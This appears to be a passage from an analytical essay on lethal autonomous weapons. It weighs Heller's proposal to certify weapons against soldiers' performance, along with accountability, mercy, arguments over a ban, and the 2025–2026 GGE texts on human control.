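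Heller replies that the weapon carries out targeting rules that people chose and decides nothing itself, so when it kills, a human has decided to kill. He adds that many accepted weapons and tactics don't involve a fresh decision about each victim. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within its range. Soldiers using barrage fire fill an area with shells or bullets without aiming at anyone in particular, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see the faces of the people below.

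Schwarz and Renic deny that they credit the machine with human decisions. They are concerned that it takes over a role that used to require human judgement. They ask whether programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is "really the same as making and affecting the in-the-moment decision to kill". They consider the torpedo a poor comparison because the AI systems that worry critics identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. Even a soldier who fires into a treeline without seeing anyone understands what it means to kill a person.

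They are right about the torpedo, at least when the target is a person in a town rather than a submarine. Heller also overreaches when he says that states have used comparable weapons for decades "without significant ethical objection". His own examples include American "signature strikes", in which drone operators kill unidentified men because their behaviour fits a pattern. Many people objected to those strikes, and they can consistently object to autonomous weapons too.

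His better reply is that if an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, a state that refuses it for the sake of dignity accepts the extra deaths. Some critics concede that this matters. Heller quotes Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who regards these weapons as wrong in themselves, as saying that fewer civilian deaths would make "a strong consequentialist case" for them. Others hold that no improvement in performance could justify the weapons. Heller admits that he cannot refute them, since one either accepts their premise or doesn't. But few people would maintain that premise however many more civilians died as a result, and anyone who thinks the number of deaths matters needs to know how well the weapons perform.

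### Who answers for a mistake

To convict someone of a war crime, a court must usually find that the person acted with intent or knowledge, or in some cases recklessness. Critics fear that nobody will meet that condition when an autonomous weapon does something nobody foresaw, such as destroying an ambulance. They call this the accountability gap.

Heller thinks the accountability gap is smaller than it looks. In one of his examples, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know it might do this, but the programmer knew it couldn't tell the two apart, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Computer logs may help investigators find out who knew what. A commander's superiors may also be liable, even if nobody can identify the perpetrator. In Naser Orić's case, the UN tribunal for the former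 Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need only show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the accused's control.

When an autonomous weapon makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, nobody is guilty. Heller's main point is that soldiers' errors can also leave nobody guilty. A soldier who attacks an ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, commits no war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. This gap in responsibility counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than soldiers do.

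Bo accepts that the gap already exists but does not think it is inevitable. It exists partly because the law mainly punishes intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to deal with unintended harm. Several people usually contribute to a strike, and each can blame faulty intelligence or someone else's estimate. AI adds data labellers, programmers and testers to the people involved. Courts may also blame the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which pilots were still blamed even though automated systems had taken over more of the flying. She wants lawyers to rethink what counts as committing the act, causing the harm and having a guilty mind, and expects more cases about people who knowingly took risks or failed to supervise.

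In his 2025 reply, Heller answers her arguments about accuracy and human-machine teams, but not this one. Their positions are partly compatible. He gives a good reason not to ban a weapon merely because it leaves a gap that soldiers also leave. But governments are still discussing new rules, and she makes a good case that they shouldn't settle for "no worse than now". Her reforms could also cover soldiers' mistakes.

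Certification produces signed approvals, so investigators would know who approved the munition and for what use. But the commander could then cite the certificate, the certifiers could cite their test results, and a court might find that everyone had acted reasonably. As a partial remedy, Cummings suggests ending American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents and making industry and the military share the burden of proving that a weapon is safe.

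### Killing that the law permits

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons on grounds they say hold even if the weapons follow the law better than people do. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the human capacity to go beyond the strict letter of the law central to how law regulates war.

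Suppose the tanks are retreating and out of fuel, and one crew is sitting on the grass eating lunch. The crew has not surrendered, so an attack is lawful, but a person watching might still hold fire. The munition would attack because the image matches a target, and greater accuracy would only make the crew's death more certain.

Heller's 2025 reply does not discuss their article. His nearest answer is a section on compassion in his 2023 article, where he points out that a bombardier or rocket crew has little chance to show mercy. He also says that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. That figure comes from Vietnam and measures how many soldiers shot at the enemy, so it doesn't show how often soldiers spared a target. Mercy can also endanger others. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and decided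 to scare him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry because the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. The man may also have gone on to kill others.

These are serious points against relying on mercy, but they do not refute the argument. The comparative test measures only compliance with the law. A soldier who attacks nine lawful targets and spares a tenth gets the same score as a machine that attacks all ten, so a weapon can pass the test and still kill more people than soldiers would. Heller recognises that some critics want less lawful violence as well as less unlawful violence, but he doesn't explain why certifiers should ignore differences in the amount of lawful violence.

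Heller's discussion of compassion also leaves out civilians who are expected to die in lawful attacks. It considers those whom soldiers kill deliberately or by mistake, but the law also permits attacks that are expected to kill some civilians, if the number is not excessive. An operator who sees a child beside a tank may call off a strike that a lawyer would have approved, and this restraint serves Heller's own aim of saving civilians.

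Heller could reply that commanders can write limits into the certificate, for example by forbidding attacks on retreating tanks or any attack when the camera detects a person on foot. Armed forces already adopt rules of engagement stricter than the law. Such rules would cover only the cases somebody thought of beforehand, though a weapon might follow them more reliably than a frightened soldier would. Nobody knows how many lives soldiers save by holding fire when they could lawfully shoot. Until Heller shows that the number is small, or that sparing people leads to more deaths than it prevents, he has answered Shany and Shereshevsky only in part.

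## What Heller's view implies for a ban or for regulation

In their 2022 article, Trabucco and Heller call efforts to stop autonomous weapons "impractical", because powerful states are investing heavily in them and would almost certainly not join a treaty against them. They also call such efforts "unethical", because a ban might make wars more violent than necessary if the weapons could come to obey the law better than soldiers do.

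Campaigners often answer the practical objection by pointing to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which more than 160 states have joined. Trabucco and Heller call the treaty a pyrrhic victory. They say nearly every state that has produced, traded or used the mines has refused to ratify it or rejected a categorical ban. This is overstated, since Italy and Britain both produced mines and joined the treaty. But the largest military powers stayed out, and in 2025 five European states near Russia decided to leave.

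The two objections to a ban weaken each other. A ban could cause deaths only where a government obeyed it and would otherwise have used autonomous weapons, so it can't cause many if the states that build the weapons ignore it. The practical objection also applies to other binding rules. The United States and Russia resisted binding rules of any kind at the November 2026 Review Conference, so they would also oppose a treaty that required certification.

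Heller has been inconsistent about whether two of these powers support a treaty. In 2023 he wrote that at least seventy states, "including the United States and the United Kingdom", had heeded the campaign's call for one. In 2022 he and Trabucco had listed both among the states that refused to support one. The 2022 account fits what the two governments have said at the UN. The 2023 footnote cites a joint statement that 70 states delivered to the General Assembly in October 2022, but a government can join a statement about autonomous weapons without wanting a treaty. Heller may have confused the states that joined the statement with those that support a treaty, because the 2022 article also counts nearly seventy supporters, based on an Amnesty International page from 2021. Correcting the mistake helps his argument that a ban is impractical.

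By 2025 Heller had made his opposition to a ban explicitly conditional, writing that if autonomous weapons cannot come to obey the law of war better than soldiers, he will "happily become a card-carrying member" of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Because he also expects states to prove that a weapon passes this test before they use it, his position amounts to a provisional ban, though he doesn't call it that. In dense cities, where he thinks machines may never match soldiers, the ban could last indefinitely. It differs from the treaty the campaign wants mainly in that good enough test results would lift it.

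### Whether the weapons make wars easier to start

Critics such as Sharkey argue that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines, because voters turn against wars when soldiers die. Heller concedes that this is the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks the critics understate it. He cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies (2019) on two Western publics, in which support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose. It fell about as much when the victims belonged to a different religion, and when the operation was more likely to succeed. If autonomous weapons spare civilians as well as soldiers, they will therefore weaken two restraints on war, and the more lives they spare, the easier it will be for governments to start one.

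Heller still doesn't think this justifies a ban, which would also bind countries that are defending themselves. He asks why a state like Ukraine should have to endanger its soldiers if machines could fight instead. High-altitude bombing, drones, rocket artillery and even sniper rifles also keep soldiers further from harm, and more precise weapons have already reduced civilian deaths. Anyone who objects to making war less deadly would have to persuade states to give up most of the weapons they developed over the past century. Heller therefore sees this as an objection to modern warfare in general. He ends the 2023 article by calling the dilemma a tragedy, because the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to abolish.

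But a state can refuse a new weapon without giving up its old ones. The effect on the number of wars should worry Heller more than most people, because he judges weapons by their consequences. To use invented numbers, if autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths in each war by 40% but made wars two-thirds more frequent, just as many civilians would die as before. The comparative test would miss this, because it is applied to one combat situation at a time. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, and the experiments measured public opinion, which is only one influence on a government. Meaningful human control would not solve the problem either, because an operator who approves every shot from a distant console is also safe from the enemy.

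### The draft rules compared with certification

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Heller has proposed no treaty text, so everything in the right-hand column below is an inference from his articles.

| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Probable fit with certification |
|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use in line with IHL; states must also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that fail the IHL test, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Fits, but Heller would add a comparison with soldiers |
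| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires | Fits in most cases |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with the law | Fits if people may exercise it before launch |
| States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks | Fits; the limits would go into the certificate |
| States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human | Fits closely, because a weapon that rewrites its parameters is no longer the one that passed the tests |
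| States should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself | Compatible, but certification doesn't require it |
| States should carry out legal reviews, realistic tests and training, and take measures against biased data and automation bias | The closest match, but without a comparison with soldiers or a pass mark |

The ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully is narrower than it seems, because a single lawful use exempts a weapon. A munition that can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, for example, might still have a lawful use over an empty desert. The rule about anticipating effects is more useful because it applies to the circumstances of each use. Heller's test would go further than both, since a weapon could satisfy them and still do worse than soldiers would.

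The draft's limits on targets, area and time are ones a careful commander would write down under certification anyway. But it gives no figures for them, so it doesn't settle how much ground or time one human decision may cover. Heller also leaves this open. Choosing a class of targets in advance would not exempt a weapon from the rules. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the GGE adopted its report that the definition still covers a weapon that determines for itself which objects within a class to attack.

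The deactivation provision does not require that anyone be able to intervene. Because of the words "and/or", a munition that destroys itself after 40 minutes would satisfy the provision even if nobody could recall it before then.

Heller's argument supports stricter rules on testing and review than the draft contains. A state that skips the tests can't meet his burden of proof, so he has good reason to want them made compulsory. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, also calls for compulsory tests, from the opposite side of the debate. Heller would probably expect less from the measures against automation bias, which states should prevent "as much as possible", because that may not be very much if he has read the psychology correctly. Certification depends less on preventing this bias because nobody has to check the machine's choices during an attack.

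The final report of September 2026 was weaker in several places. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it left out design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The omission of design and development should bother Heller as much as it bothers campaigners, since engineers do most of the work in Cummings's design layer at that stage. The report kept legal reviews. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate listed them among the duties that the text expressed with "must", where the December draft had "should". Türkiye added that it understood "must" to reflect only each state's existing obligations.

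### Whether the texts require real-time supervision

When In den Bosch presented the final report, he described its central requirement as "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript. States had argued about changing the order from "human judgment and control" at the GGE's last session, according to another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel supported the new order because the old phrase, as a single concept, could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Pakistan preferred the old order because it feared that "control" on its own might suggest that a machine could control itself.

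Neither wording requires the constant supervision that Heller attacks. Türkiye put on record that states should not read the text as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye opposes a binding treaty, but supporters of stronger rules agreed on this point. The ICRC told the session that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Norway, which wanted stricter wording, also accepted that control need not be constant or direct.

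The states disagreed more seriously about whether a judgement before launch is enough. Under one of the chair's drafts, people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. This is very close to certification. Norway objected that the draft seemed to make a decision before activation sufficient. Its delegate pointed out that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that the determination would replace control. A state that decided in good faith that a weapon would comply would have done its duty, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards.

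Both countries were willing to build on a proposal by Ireland to require people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. Singapore's delegate called this impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the wording did not mean constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

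Israel thought even the chair's draft was too strict, because it might require a human determination for each use. Certification seems to fall between these positions. It requires a commander to decide on each mission, which is more than Israel would accept, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to act on a new judgement after launch. Norway's wording better handles the case of refugees who drive into a munition's search area. It would give a commander who learned about the refugees some way to act, without requiring anyone to watch every second of the flight.

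Other states and groups wanted more than the final text gave them. Bangladesh said that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria did not want it to permit nominal human involvement. Article 36, the NGO that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", took a harder line, arguing in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that states must not permit any weapon that lacks such control. A November 2024 version of the rolling text was close to this position. It prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the draft said only that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it.

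Heller's objection to real-time supervision therefore applies much more to ICRAC's conditions than to anything the GGE agreed. To object to the GGE's text, he would have to argue that people shouldn't keep even the ability to intervene, and his evidence doesn't support that.

### Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want prohibitions that the GGE's text lacks. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, notably because such weapons would be indiscriminate. Stop Killer Robots, as Trabucco and Heller quote it, would ban weapons that "do not allow for meaningful control". Its ban would cover many of the same weapons, since people can hardly control a weapon if they can't foresee what it will do.

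Heller would probably reject a ban on weapons merely because they are unpredictable. When Schwarz and Renic complained that AI systems are inherently unpredictable, Heller replied that soldiers and ordinary weapons also make errors. He asked what the moral objection would be if a machine's unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians. This is a good answer for a munition that wrongly attacks one vehicle in a thousand, because testers can measure that rate and compare it with soldiers' error rate, even if nobody knows which vehicle it will be. It doesn't work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field or flies into surroundings unlike any in its tests. Nobody knows the error rate of such a weapon, so the state could not meet Heller's burden of proof. In those cases, his test and the ICRC's ban would lead to the same result.

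There is less room for agreement about weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots would ban them "even when used with human control", because it believes they reduce people to data points. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the GGE's last session, recommends prohibiting weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The ICRC's legal reason is that civilians and fighters who are wounded or surrendering are protected from attack, and it thinks recognising them takes difficult human assessments in the context of each attack. Its moral reason is the title of a December blog post, ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

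Heller thinks the legal reason overstates how much judgement the law requires. IHL mostly relies on things an attacker can see, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands, and Trabucco and Heller expect machines to recognise these signs eventually if they can't already. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. For situations a weapon can't handle, he and Trabucco suggest letting it attack only categories that are "without question, targetable".

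Surrender is the easiest case for Heller, though. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise a hand, and from the air may look much like one taking cover. The law protects only the wounded soldier. Trabucco and Heller mention incapacitated soldiers but answer only the point about surrender. Human soldiers also find it hard to tell the wounded from those taking cover, so the difficulty does not prove that a machine would do worse, but a state would have to test how well such a weapon makes the distinction before certifying it.

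The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a school becomes a military target only if, for example, enemy troops are using it, and they may have left by the time the weapon strikes. Trabucco and Heller suggest a similar restriction as a remedy for weapons that can't otherwise comply, but the ICRC wants it to apply to all autonomous weapons. Heller's test would presumably let a weapon attack the school if it could detect at least as well as soldiers could whether the troops were still there.

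A munition that attacks tanks on farmland could satisfy both the ICRC and Heller, because it targets the vehicle and not the crew directly. But they would disagree about a weapon that targets uniformed soldiers in a trench line after all the civilians have left. Heller would allow it if the army showed in tests that the weapon recognised wounded and surrendering soldiers at least as well as infantry do. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would prohibit it regardless of the test results.
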